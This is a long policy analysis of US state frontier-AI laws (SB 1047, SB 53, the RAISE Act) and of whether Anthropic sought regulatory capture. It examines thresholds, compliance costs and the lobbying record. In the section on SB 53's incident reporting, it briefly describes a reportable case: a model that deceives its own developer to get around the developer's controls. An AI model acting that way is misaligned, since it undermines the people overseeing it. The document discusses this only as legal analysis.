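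New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with similar measures. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that it applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. A frontier model normally had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. But according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), the threshold was only $5 million for a smaller model that learned from a larger one and had similar capabilities. The $100 million total would still have exempted a startup whose only frontier model was a low-cost one of this kind. Willkie (2025) reported that the state could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

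That version never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature's leaders had already agreed to rewrite the act when she signed it on 19 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces the cost test with California's revenue test and cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

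Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, published on 7 July 2025, recommended basing thresholds on some combination of compute, cost, revenue, research spending and test results. Its examples were annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The company asked startups where they thought the thresholds should be set.

| Measure | Compute and spending | Revenue | Maximum penalty |
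|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | No test | 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30% |
| RAISE Act as passed | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or over $5 million for a derived model; over $100 million in total | No test | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the full duties | $1 million per violation |
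| RAISE Act as amended | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the full duties | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Anthropic's proposal | Research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year; no compute figure | About $100 million | No figure |

### What SB 53 asks of a smaller developer

Amodei's account of the $500 million line differs from press coverage. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*, a September 2025 news article, reported, citing Politico, that frontier developers below the line would still have to disclose high-level safety details. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't quite match either description.

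It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A startup that stays below 10^26 operations is free of the law altogether. A company above the compute line has these duties:

| Subject | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
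|---|---|---|
| Report with each new model | Website, contact method, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one; review it every year; explain material changes within 30 days |
| Risks from using models internally | None | Send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months |
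| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same |
| False statements | None about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | Also none about following its framework |
| Whistleblowers | No gagging or retaliation; tell staff their rights | Also an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates |
| State penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

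Amodei was wrong to write that SB 53 exempts any company below $500 million. It exempts those companies only from the expensive duties and the fines. The mistake doesn't matter for nearly all startups, because they never train a model with anywhere near 10^26 operations. The few that do must publish the seven facts in the first row, but these are the kind a company puts on its product page anyway, and they can include them in a longer document about the model. None of the seven is a safety test result, so "high-level safety details" was also too strong.

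The duty to report incidents is more demanding, but it would seldom apply. Most reportable incidents involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A lab would need decent monitoring to notice this, but SB 53 doesn't require a small developer to look for incidents, and the reporting deadline runs only from when the developer discovers one.

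A small developer that skips its report breaks the law, but the section on civil penalties names only large developers. A safety employee at a company of either size who faces retaliation from it for reporting a serious danger can still ask a court to stop it, and the court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

New York's amended law follows the same two tiers, with 72 hours for incident reports instead of 15 days. Unlike California's law, New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also bars a large frontier developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, renewing it every two years, and paying a share of the regulator's costs. Of all these provisions, this one most resembles the entry licences that Stigler wrote about, but only loosely. The statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a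 new entrant doesn't have to file one until its revenue passes $500 million.

### Where the exemption came from

Amodei's claim to have proposed an early version of the exemption fits the dates. Anthropic published its figure of about $100 million on 7 July 2025. In an analysis from the same month, a committee of the California State Assembly added a revenue threshold of $100 million to SB 53 for the same purpose, to spare smaller startups. This doesn't show that the committee got the idea from Anthropic, and a year earlier SB 1047 had already included different provisions meant to spare small developers.

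A difference between the July version and the final law may explain Amodei's mistake. *SB 53 FAQs*, a defence of the bill posted on the Effective Altruism Forum when the revenue threshold was $100 million, says that small open-source developers "aren't affected at all". In September, lawmakers raised the threshold to $500 million and gave lighter duties to the frontier developers below it (California State Assembly, 2025). Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million benefited from the change, while any company below $100 million that trains a frontier model went from no duties to a few.

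Nobody outside the negotiations can say who asked for the higher figure. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reported that the late changes came out of discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits, the office of Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, did not say. Anthropic's own example would have put more medium-sized companies under the full duties than the law does, so the final text was a setback for the company if it was trying to burden its smaller competitors.

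### Who gains from a fixed cost

Suppose that full compliance costs every developer $1 million a year. That is 10 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 million, 0.2 percent at $500 million, and about 0.014 percent at $7 billion, Anthropic's annualised revenue when Amodei wrote his statement. As a share of revenue, the smallest of these companies pays 700 times as much as Anthropic. Even people who favour regulation accept that compliance is harder for small companies. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, grants that large restaurant chains probably have an easier time with food safety rules than small restaurants do.

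The idea of raising rivals' costs can be written as a simple condition. Let F be the incumbent's own cost, S the sales it picks up from weakened rivals, and m its profit margin on those sales. The incumbent gains only if

m × S > F.

Suppose a rule costs an incumbent $1 million in compliance and drives two of its twenty startup competitors, each with $10 million in revenue, out of business. If the incumbent wins half of their $20 million in sales at a 20 percent margin, it earns an extra $2 million, twice its compliance cost. If the rule exempts startups, both companies survive and the incumbent gains no sales, so it is $1 million worse off than it would be without the rule. Its small competitors are then slightly better placed against it than before.

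Even with startups exempt, a rule could help Anthropic if its large rivals had to spend more than it did to comply. Anthropic (2025) came close to giving this as a reason when it endorsed SB 53. It wrote that the law would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did, and that without it, labs might cut back their safety programmes to compete. A less charitable reading is that Anthropic wanted to stop its rivals from saving money by doing less than it does.

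But the amounts are far too small to make this a business strategy. If Anthropic paid nothing extra and a rival paid the whole $1 million, the difference would be 0.014 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Even that difference is doubtful, since the endorsement lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices. SB 53 also fines a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, which works against careful companies because many precise promises are easier to break than a few vague ones. Anthropic would gain more from the power to shape later rules around its existing practices, which one staffer in the study by Wei and colleagues suspected large companies of wanting.

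SB 53 may also help small developers by setting up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Mintz's *California's SB 53 and Emerging AI Regulation* (2025) suggests that this could reduce the advantages of dominant companies. An incumbent that wanted to keep competitors out would have no reason to support cheap public computing. But the clause takes effect only if the state funds it, and the consortium's job is only to write a plan, so any benefit from CalCompute is still uncertain.

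### Growing past the line

Investors worry about the startups that succeed. A startup whose revenue grows past $500 million takes on a whole set of new duties at once, and a badly designed threshold can make it profitable to stay small. At a compliance cost of $1 million, however, a company with $501 million in revenue would lose only 0.2 percent of it, too little to justify turning away customers. The threshold is also based on the previous year's revenue, so a growing company can know in advance that the duties will apply.

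The jump would matter more if the duties became more expensive. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4 percent of revenue from a company that had just reached $500 million and 0.3 percent from one with $7 billion. A company near the threshold would have to take that expense seriously. The objection is therefore weak against the laws of 2025 but would be stronger against stricter laws with the same thresholds.

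A startup can also exceed the revenue threshold without increasing its own sales, because the test counts affiliates' revenue. If a large company takes control of a small frontier lab, the parent's revenue counts toward the lab's total. A minority investor's revenue counts only if the investment brings control. Counting the parent's revenue seems reasonable, since the parent can pay for compliance staff, but it slightly reduces what a young lab is worth to a buyer.

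Some companies may also feel pressure to comply before they have to. Mintz advises startups to adopt SB 53's practices voluntarily to reassure others that they are ready and to protect their reputations. If investors or large customers came to expect this, a startup could end up paying to follow rules that exempt it, though it could choose which parts were worth the money.

### Passing the burden to customers

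A startup that builds its product on Claude or another company's model doesn't train a frontier model, so it has little compliance work to do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) distinguishes the developers that New York's law covers from companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. SB 53 also seems not to cover a startup that fine-tunes an existing frontier model. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that the person has used or intends to use, so the original developer's compute shouldn't count against the startup.

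Critics can answer that the law still burdens large developers' customers, through prices and contracts. The effect on prices would be small. If Anthropic passed on the full $1 million in proportion to what each customer spends, a startup with a bill of $100,000 a year would pay about $14 more. The effect of contracts is harder to assess. A developer that has promised in its framework to restrict dangerous uses may write those restrictions into its terms, or hold back a model that a startup was counting on, which would hurt the startup much more than paying $14. But developers did both before any law required a framework, so only part of the inconvenience would be due to SB 53.

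SB 1047 would have affected customers more directly. It would have required the operator of a large computing cluster to identify any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model, ask what the computing was for, and be able to shut the customer's work down. It would also have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers. SB 53 has neither provision. The objection about customers was fair in 2024, at least for those who rented huge amounts of computing, but little in the later laws supports it.

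### Many states at once

Fifty light state laws may do harm even if one does not. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues that state rules on model development impose costs on the rest of the country that far outweigh the benefits within the state, and that developers can do little to reduce those costs. This is a serious point, because a company can't sensibly train a different model for each state, so it has to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere.

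If each of fifty states added $1 million in compliance costs, the $50 million total would be 10 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold and 0.7 percent for one with $7 billion. That total assumes the company starts from scratch in every state. Once it has written a safety framework for California, it spends very little more to satisfy a second state that requires the same one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the three main frontier bills of 2025 shared core transparency rules but differed in some notable provisions. New York then rewrote its act to match California's definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a 2026 draft federal law that also closely follows California's and New York's. SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

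Most of the patchwork that startups complain about has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI bills in 2025. Only a dozen, in nine states, were AI safety bills, compared with 320 on deepfakes and 33 broad consumer protection bills similar to a law in Colorado. SB 53's size thresholds don't exempt startups from the other bills, but the safety groups that backed SB 53 aren't responsible for those bills.

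Amodei partly agreed with this objection. Like Clark, he preferred a federal standard, and he said Anthropic had supported SB 53 because Congress was too slow. His reply works as long as states copy one another. They had begun to diverge by September 2026, when Massachusetts considered making developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. But any costs of such divergence would fall mainly on the largest developers, because the expensive duties start at the same high thresholds.

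### Thresholds that move

In 2024 Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that a size threshold would not exempt startups for long. According to a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, computing improves so fast that a threshold of 10^26 operations would soon cover many models besides those of the technology giants. His interviewer added that the bill's parameters would have caught an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s. That example is wrong, because a G4 could do roughly a billion operations a second and would have needed about three billion years to reach 10^26.

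Midha's own argument is sound for any law that measures compute alone, but the cost test in one version of SB 1047 addresses it. A model reaches both thresholds at once if 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, or one dollar per 10^18 operations. If the price then halves, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations, so the effective compute threshold doubles. The bill let a state agency reset the compute figure from 2027, but lowering it to 10^25 would not have covered any new model that cost less than $100 million to train from scratch. Only the legislature could change the dollar amount, as the California State Assembly noted in its analysis of the bill.

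SB 53 is more exposed to Midha's argument in one respect, because its lower tier depends on compute alone. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies will legally count as frontier developers. They will have to publish the seven facts and report incidents, but the expensive duties won't apply until their revenue passes $500 million. An earlier draft would have worried investors more, because it let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. The September amendments replaced that power with a yearly report from the state's Department of Technology, which can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

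A later legislature could lower any size threshold. SB 53 includes a finding that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. On the day Anthropic endorsed the bill, it called the threshold of 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point", asked for more detailed disclosures, and said that regulators should be able to update the rules.

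Later events partly bore out the investors' fear. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. The proposal exempted small companies by covering only developers that also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Those developers would have much heavier duties than in 2025. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire independent evaluators, and the government would have some way to block or deter dangerous releases. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told WIRED in July 2026 that transparency and self-reporting were no longer sufficient for the most powerful systems.

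Investors had warned about lower thresholds, but the revenue threshold in Anthropic's proposals rose from $100 million in 2025 to $500 million in 2026. The larger change was in what companies above the thresholds would have to do. A company well below both the revenue threshold and the $1 billion threshold for research spending had no more to fear from the new framework than from the old law. But a startup founder who heard in 2025 that the rules were light, and who hoped to become a large developer by 2028, had good reason to ask how light they would be by then.

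### Young labs with money and no revenue

The exemption is least convincing for the few startups that could compete with Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz argues in *What counts as an AI startup* that thresholds for compute and training cost "aren't built for the realities of how AI is made today" and still risk catching startups at the forefront of innovation. Under SB 1047 or the first version of the RAISE Act, a two-year-old lab with no sales could have spent $110 million on training one model and faced the same duties as Google.

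The revenue test in SB 53 solves this problem, and an amendment solved it in New York. Such a lab would publish its seven facts and report any serious incident, but the rest of the law would not apply until it had enough revenue. Andreessen Horowitz would rather regulate harmful uses of AI and leave development alone, as Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. This would relieve the labs that train models, but many more startups use AI than train frontier models, so rules about use could easily affect more small companies than SB 53 does.

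Several proposals from 2026 counted research spending as an alternative to revenue. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, a frontier developer is large if it has more than $500 million in revenue from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, a federal bill requires both at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years, so a lab that hadn't begun to sell anything would be exempt. Anthropic had already mentioned $1 billion in research or capital spending as an example threshold in July 2025, before the row with Sacks died down.

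Fernandez told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup meeting Anthropic's threshold. WIRED named Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral as startups that might do so before long. Each had raised billions of dollars. They are unusual startups, but they matter to a theory of capture because they are potential competitors of Anthropic. For a lab that spends $1 billion a year on research, compliance at $1 million would add 0.1 percent to its costs, and even $20 million would add only 2 percent. That seems too little to keep such a lab out of the market. If the government could block releases, it could do much more harm to a lab with only one product, depending on how fairly it used that power.

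WIRED thought Anthropic would do better to argue that any company able to build a powerful model should follow the same rules because the risks are the same. That argument fits the purpose of such laws, since a model's ability to help someone make a weapon doesn't depend on its developer's sales, but it doesn't fit well with Amodei's 2025 reply. *More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter essay, calls the law's thresholds for companies of different sizes "politically understandable but logically inconsistent". Supporters can defend the inconsistency while the most dangerous models all come from rich companies, but once a small lab builds one, they will have to choose between exempting it and regulating one of Anthropic's competitors.

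## The reply from the lobbying record

Sacks called Anthropic "principally responsible" for the state regulatory frenzy, a claim that can be checked against letters, votes and transcripts. In *AI #138 Part 2*, Mowshowitz answered that Anthropic had nothing to do with the origin of the bills. He said it had demanded a much weaker SB 1047 and still hadn't endorsed it, and that it would oppose most state AI bills if asked. The record largely supports him on SB 1047, but Anthropic had more influence on SB 53 than he suggests.

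### Who wrote SB 1047

In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means they help draft it and campaign for it. After SB 1047 was vetoed, Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, which many effective altruists read, published a history of the bill that relied mostly on anonymous supporters. State senator Scott Wiener had attended "AI salons" in San Francisco in 2023, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future. An ex-girlfriend of Alexander's also explained AI risk to a state senator. She hadn't known that states had senators, and she worked out her pitch in the car on the way. Wiener has told Lawfare, a site about law and national security, that people at AI labs helped interest him in the subject. Some of them may have worked at Anthropic, but that would be very different from a company writing a bill.

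Alexander credits much of the bill's detail to its three co-sponsors. One was the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Examining SB 1047, California's Proposed AI Legislation* specifies. Another was Encode, then called Encode Justice, which teenagers had founded to give young people a voice on AI. The third, Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group that wants AI's benefits to reach more people, contributed the plan for a public computing cluster.

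The sponsors' most visible link to a frontier lab was to Elon Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, was also xAI's safety adviser, and xAI supported the bill. He also held about $20 million of equity in an AI company, which he gave away after critics called it a conflict of interest. Anyone looking for a backer who stood to profit from the bill had more reason to suspect Hendrycks than Anthropic, at least until he gave up the shares.

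Anthropic got involved with SB 1047 late and wanted the bill to do less. On 23 July 2024, more than five months after Wiener introduced it, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. The company wanted less state enforcement before any harm had happened, and it proposed dropping the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have overseen the law. Wiener told Lawfare that he was "not wedded to" the division and was "quite open" to Anthropic's amendment.

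The committee adopted many of the company's suggestions but left out many others. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new version as about halfway between the original bill and the one it had asked for. It believed that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs" but was "not certain of this". Alexander counts this as support, while Mowshowitz says that Anthropic conspicuously failed to endorse the bill. Mowshowitz's reading is closer to the letter. A company that expected SB 1047 to cripple its competitors would probably have shown more enthusiasm.

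The same letters are good evidence that Anthropic could change legislation. It asked for a long list of amendments to a contested bill and got many of them within a month. Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest, so someone who thinks the original SB 1047 was better for the public could accuse Anthropic of capture. But the accusation would be that Anthropic weakened a safety bill, the reverse of what Sacks alleged.

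### Who fought it

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Alexander, who is not neutral, calls Andreessen Horowitz's campaign against the bill the most confrontational and dishonest. Other opponents included the investors Ron Conway, Garry Tan and Reid Hoffman, though a year later Hoffman was defending Anthropic against Sacks. The AI Now Institute, a research group that distrusts both the industry and its safety programmes, says in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that large parts of the technology industry fought even this narrow bill "with all their might".

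Some opponents of SB 1047 were politicians, including Nancy Pelosi. On 19 August 2024, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the speaker of the California Assembly that the latest amendments had improved the bill but that "substantial problems" remained with its basic design. So not everyone who opposed the bill represented a company protecting its profits.

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. In a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, Californians favoured it by 62 percent to 25. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Supporters had accepted that limit to reassure startups. Alexander doubts that anyone really holds Newsom's stated view. He suspects, without offering direct evidence, that Newsom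 was returning favours to Conway, who had helped him survive a recall election in 2021.

### How SB 53 came about

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a panel of advisers on AI. The first name on it was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had attacked SB 1047 in *Fortune* and whose startup had funding from Andreessen Horowitz. Li led the panel's work with Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar. They published a draft report in March 2025 and a final version in June. In the final version, they said that evidence that AI contributes to weapons risks and to concerns about loss of control had grown even since the draft.

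Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, with Encode again among its sponsors. The bill at first dealt with whistleblowers and the public computing cluster. On 9 July he added requirements to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and said he was following the panel's recommendations. Anthropic had published its own proposal for a transparency law two days earlier.

| Date | Legislators, governor and panel | Anthropic |
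|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | No public step |
| July 2024 | Committee considers the bill | Offers support if legislators amend it |
| August 2024 | Committee adopts many of Anthropic's changes; both houses pass the bill | Tells Newsom that benefits "likely" exceed costs |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes the bill and names a panel | No public step |
| January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 | No public step |
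| March 2025 | Panel publishes its draft report | Publishes a response to the draft |
| July 2025 | Wiener adds the transparency duties; a committee adds a revenue threshold | Publishes its own transparency proposal |
| September 2025 | Legislature passes SB 53; Newsom signs it | Endorses the bill shortly before the final vote |

These dates support Sacks's accusation more than the SB 1047 dates do. Two days is too short to draft a law, so the resemblance between Anthropic's proposal and Wiener's amendments means either that both drew on the panel's work or that the company and the senator's staff had already been talking. Both may be true, especially since Amodei says Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller companies. Mowshowitz's statement that Anthropic had nothing to do with the origin of the bills is fair for the January 2025 version but doubtful for the one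 that became law.

Even so, the panel's draft came out almost four months before Anthropic's proposal, and the governor who had vetoed SB 1047 had chosen the panel. Anthropic later announced that Cuéllar would join as its first chief global affairs officer, which an accuser could reasonably call a revolving door between regulators and industry. But Cuéllar was one of the panel's three leaders, Li had been on the other side of the fight over SB 1047, and Cuéllar's later job is weak evidence of what he wanted while he was leading the panel.

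Some people who feared catastrophe also doubted that Anthropic had backed a strong law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient" when companies themselves report that their models may help people develop biological weapons.

### Sacks's own account of the states

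Soon after Newsom signed SB 53, Sacks explained the wave of state AI legislation on the All-In podcast without pointing to Anthropic. According to the transcript in Speak AI's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models, State AI Regulation*, he said that all fifty states had introduced AI bills in 2025, more than a thousand in total, and had passed 118 laws. He said this was because everyone seemed "motivated by the imperative to do something on AI" without knowing what that something should be.

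Sacks spent longest on a Colorado law of May 2024 that bans "algorithmic discrimination". It can make developers and users of AI liable when automated decisions have a worse effect on a protected group. Sacks feared that companies could comply only by building political bias into their models. Even if he was right, the law addresses discrimination in lending and similar decisions, not catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz could remember Anthropic endorsing only one state bill outright, SB 53, and endorsing one of the 118 laws doesn't make a company principally responsible for the others.

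Sacks could answer that SB 53 matters more than its share of the total because other states copy California. He called it "the camel's nose under the tent" and said that Wiener's allies had 17 more AI bills ready. New York later decided to match California's definitions, which gives his argument some support. But to blame Anthropic for other states' copies, he would have to show that SB 53 would have failed without the company's endorsement, and Wiener had already got a much harsher bill through both houses without one.

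Mowshowitz seems to have made a mistake of his own about the podcast. He wrote that Sacks had praised SB 53 only a week earlier as a good candidate for a national framework. On All-In, Sacks said that if reporting on safety risks were all there was to the law, it would be "a bunch of red tape" and "it wouldn't be so bad". He added that fifty such reporting regimes would be "a trap for startups", although one of the hosts had just mentioned that the law was for developers with half a billion dollars in revenue. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, likewise reported that he thought the bill wasn't bad by itself. These remarks show that Sacks tolerated SB 53 rather than praised it, so Mowshowitz overstated his support unless he had another remark in mind.

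It was Wiener who recommended SB 53 as a national standard, in February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The weaker version of Mowshowitz's point is still useful: about two weeks before Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, he thought the one state law it had endorsed would be bearable on its own. Other opponents also objected more to the number of laws than to SB 53 itself. Day (2025), in *How California just got AI regulation all wrong*, an opinion piece that the American Innovators Network republished, conceded that SB 53 created some transparency and complained mainly about the lack of a federal framework.

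### What the incumbents' opposition proves

Safety advocates argued that if SB 1047 had protected the largest AI companies from competition, those companies would have wanted it. Alexander wrote that three of the biggest had publicly opposed it, and that this had proved the people who called it a plot by large AI companies "exactly wrong". He was disappointed that, as far as he knew, no opponent had changed their mind.

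The opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta is evidence against the idea that safety rules help large AI companies in general, but it does much less to rule out the idea that they help Anthropic in particular. Suppose someone starts out thinking three explanations are equally likely: the bill would help all the large companies, it would help Anthropic at the others' expense, or it would give no company an advantage. Suppose also that the chance of OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposing the bill is 10 percent under the first explanation and 90 percent under each of the other two. After seeing them oppose it, this person should lower the probability of the first explanation from 33 percent to about 5 percent and raise each of the others to about 47 percent. The explanation that the bill favours Anthropic becomes more likely because Anthropic's rivals would fight such a bill.

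Other evidence is needed to distinguish those two. Anthropic asked for a weaker bill, which counts against the idea that it sought a special advantage, though it may also have wanted lower costs for itself. xAI's support also fits the theory poorly, since Musk had no reason to do Anthropic a favour. The later laws cost far too little to comply with for a difference in costs between Anthropic and OpenAI to matter commercially. The narrow theory is consistent with the incumbents' opposition, but little else supports it.

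Companies can also misjudge their interests, or oppose a rule that would help them because they fear the next one. A large developer might gain a little from SB 1047's burden on competitors and still fight the bill over its liability provisions. Opposition therefore shows what a company expected on balance, and only if its executives had thought carefully.

The argument is hard to extend to SB 53. According to Nolan, Anthropic was the only major lab to back the bill, but failing to back a bill is not the same as fighting it. Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025), an October newsletter from a group that campaigns for a better internet, described SB 53 as the result of a year-long effort to align the interests of policymakers, technology leaders and safety advocates. The title probably overstates the industry's support, but large companies evidently found SB 53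 more acceptable than SB 1047. Advocates therefore have good evidence that Big Tech fought SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, but much weaker evidence that it fought SB 53, which he signed.

### Amodei's statement of 21 October

Amodei's statement, published a week after Sacks's post, has little to do with who wrote the bills. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) presented it as a response to Sacks, but Amodei never names him and refers only to "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about the company's positions.

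Most of the statement describes Anthropic's good relations with the administration. Amodei lists a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War, an offer of Claude across the federal government for $1, and the use of Claude on classified networks and at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He says Anthropic had publicly praised Trump's AI Action Plan, supported his efforts to expand energy supply and joined a White House pledge on healthcare. Amodei had talked with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania. The company had hired Republicans as well as Democrats and had former senior Trump officials on its advisory council.

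This is a good answer to anyone who thought Anthropic was an enemy of the administration, but it doesn't address the accusation of regulatory capture, because a company can sell to the Pentagon and also seek rules that hurt its competitors. It may even be unhelpful, since government contracts and well-connected advisers are among the things that people who study capture look for.

Amodei addresses the accusation more directly when he discusses the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He says Anthropic disagreed with this "single proposed amendment" in Trump's budget bill because it would have stopped states from acting without creating a federal rule instead. He had proposed a national standard months earlier. He adds that many other organisations opposed the moratorium and that the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

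Anthropic did lobby against the moratorium, as Mowshowitz acknowledges, and so arguably helped preserve states' ability to pass every law that followed, but a great many others did too. Encode, which OpenAI later subpoenaed, ran a coalition of more than 200 organisations against the measure, according to TechCrunch's *California's new AI safety law shows regulation and innovation don't have to* (2025). The decisive change seems to have come from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. NYU Stern's *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025) reports that the Senate struck the measure after she withdrew her support. She said that Congress couldn't block state laws until it had passed federal ones, such as her own bill to protect children online. Sacks blamed Republicans' anger at large technology companies, which they accused of censoring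 conservatives. Neither explanation gives Anthropic a leading role. The 99 votes are also weaker evidence of senators' convictions than Amodei implies, since few politicians want to back a measure that has already lost.

He then argues that selling advanced American chips to Chinese data centres is a greater threat to America's lead than a single state law that covers only the largest companies. He says Anthropic is the only frontier company to restrict sales of its AI services to companies under Chinese control, and that it has given up significant revenue by doing so. The lost revenue is some evidence that the company will accept a loss for its principles. He is also implicitly criticising the administration's allies in the chip industry. None of this has any bearing on who was behind the bills in Sacramento.

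The statement doesn't mention SB 1047 or the phrase "regulatory capture". Amodei doesn't say who drafted SB 53, when Anthropic first spoke to Wiener's office, or which changes it asked for apart from the exemption. These omissions are odd, because his best evidence was the 2024 letters, which show Anthropic arguing for a lighter law during the biggest state fight over AI to date. Perhaps he didn't want to remind the White House that his company had ended up mildly in favour of a bill that Sacks detested. As a result, Mowshowitz, who doesn't work for Anthropic, defended the company better on this point than Amodei did.

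### The charge turned back on the accusers

Some of Anthropic's defenders replied that the people complaining about capture had captured the government themselves. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that a handful of business associates of the investor Peter Thiel and executives from Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, "literally occupy every key AI position" in the US government. Mowshowitz called Sacks's post projection and described the aim of deregulation as "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that AI would escape the legal responsibilities of people who do the same work.

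The ties are real, though "every" is an exaggeration. Sacks co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures and had worked with Thiel at PayPal. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. In that firm's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, credits Sacks and "Sriram, our former colleague". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had worked for Thiel and Scale AI.

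Sacks also had money at stake. *The New York Times* reported on 30 November 2025 that he held hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI, which his policies might help. Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and said his side had already refuted its accusations in detail. He had ethics waivers from the White House that legally allowed him to do the job, but he still had a financial interest, since someone who owns part of many AI startups would benefit from light regulation even if he never made a decision about any one of them. A December 2025 profile, *What does Trump's AI czar want?*, describes him standing beside the president for a law favourable to the cryptocurrency industry and again for an order limiting state regulation of AI.

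The accusers' views should be checked by date too, as Clark's and Amodei's were. Krishnan's side held this theory of regulation before he entered government. In *SB 1047 passes the CA house we discuss*, a 2024 episode of Aarthi and Sriram, the podcast he hosts with his wife, one of the speakers says that the European privacy law GDPR was probably the best thing that could have happened to the social-network monopolies, because it made it hard for startups to compete. So the worry about incumbents doesn't seem to have been invented for October 2025. But Krishnan was working for Andreessen Horowitz at the time, so he already had a professional reason to hold it.

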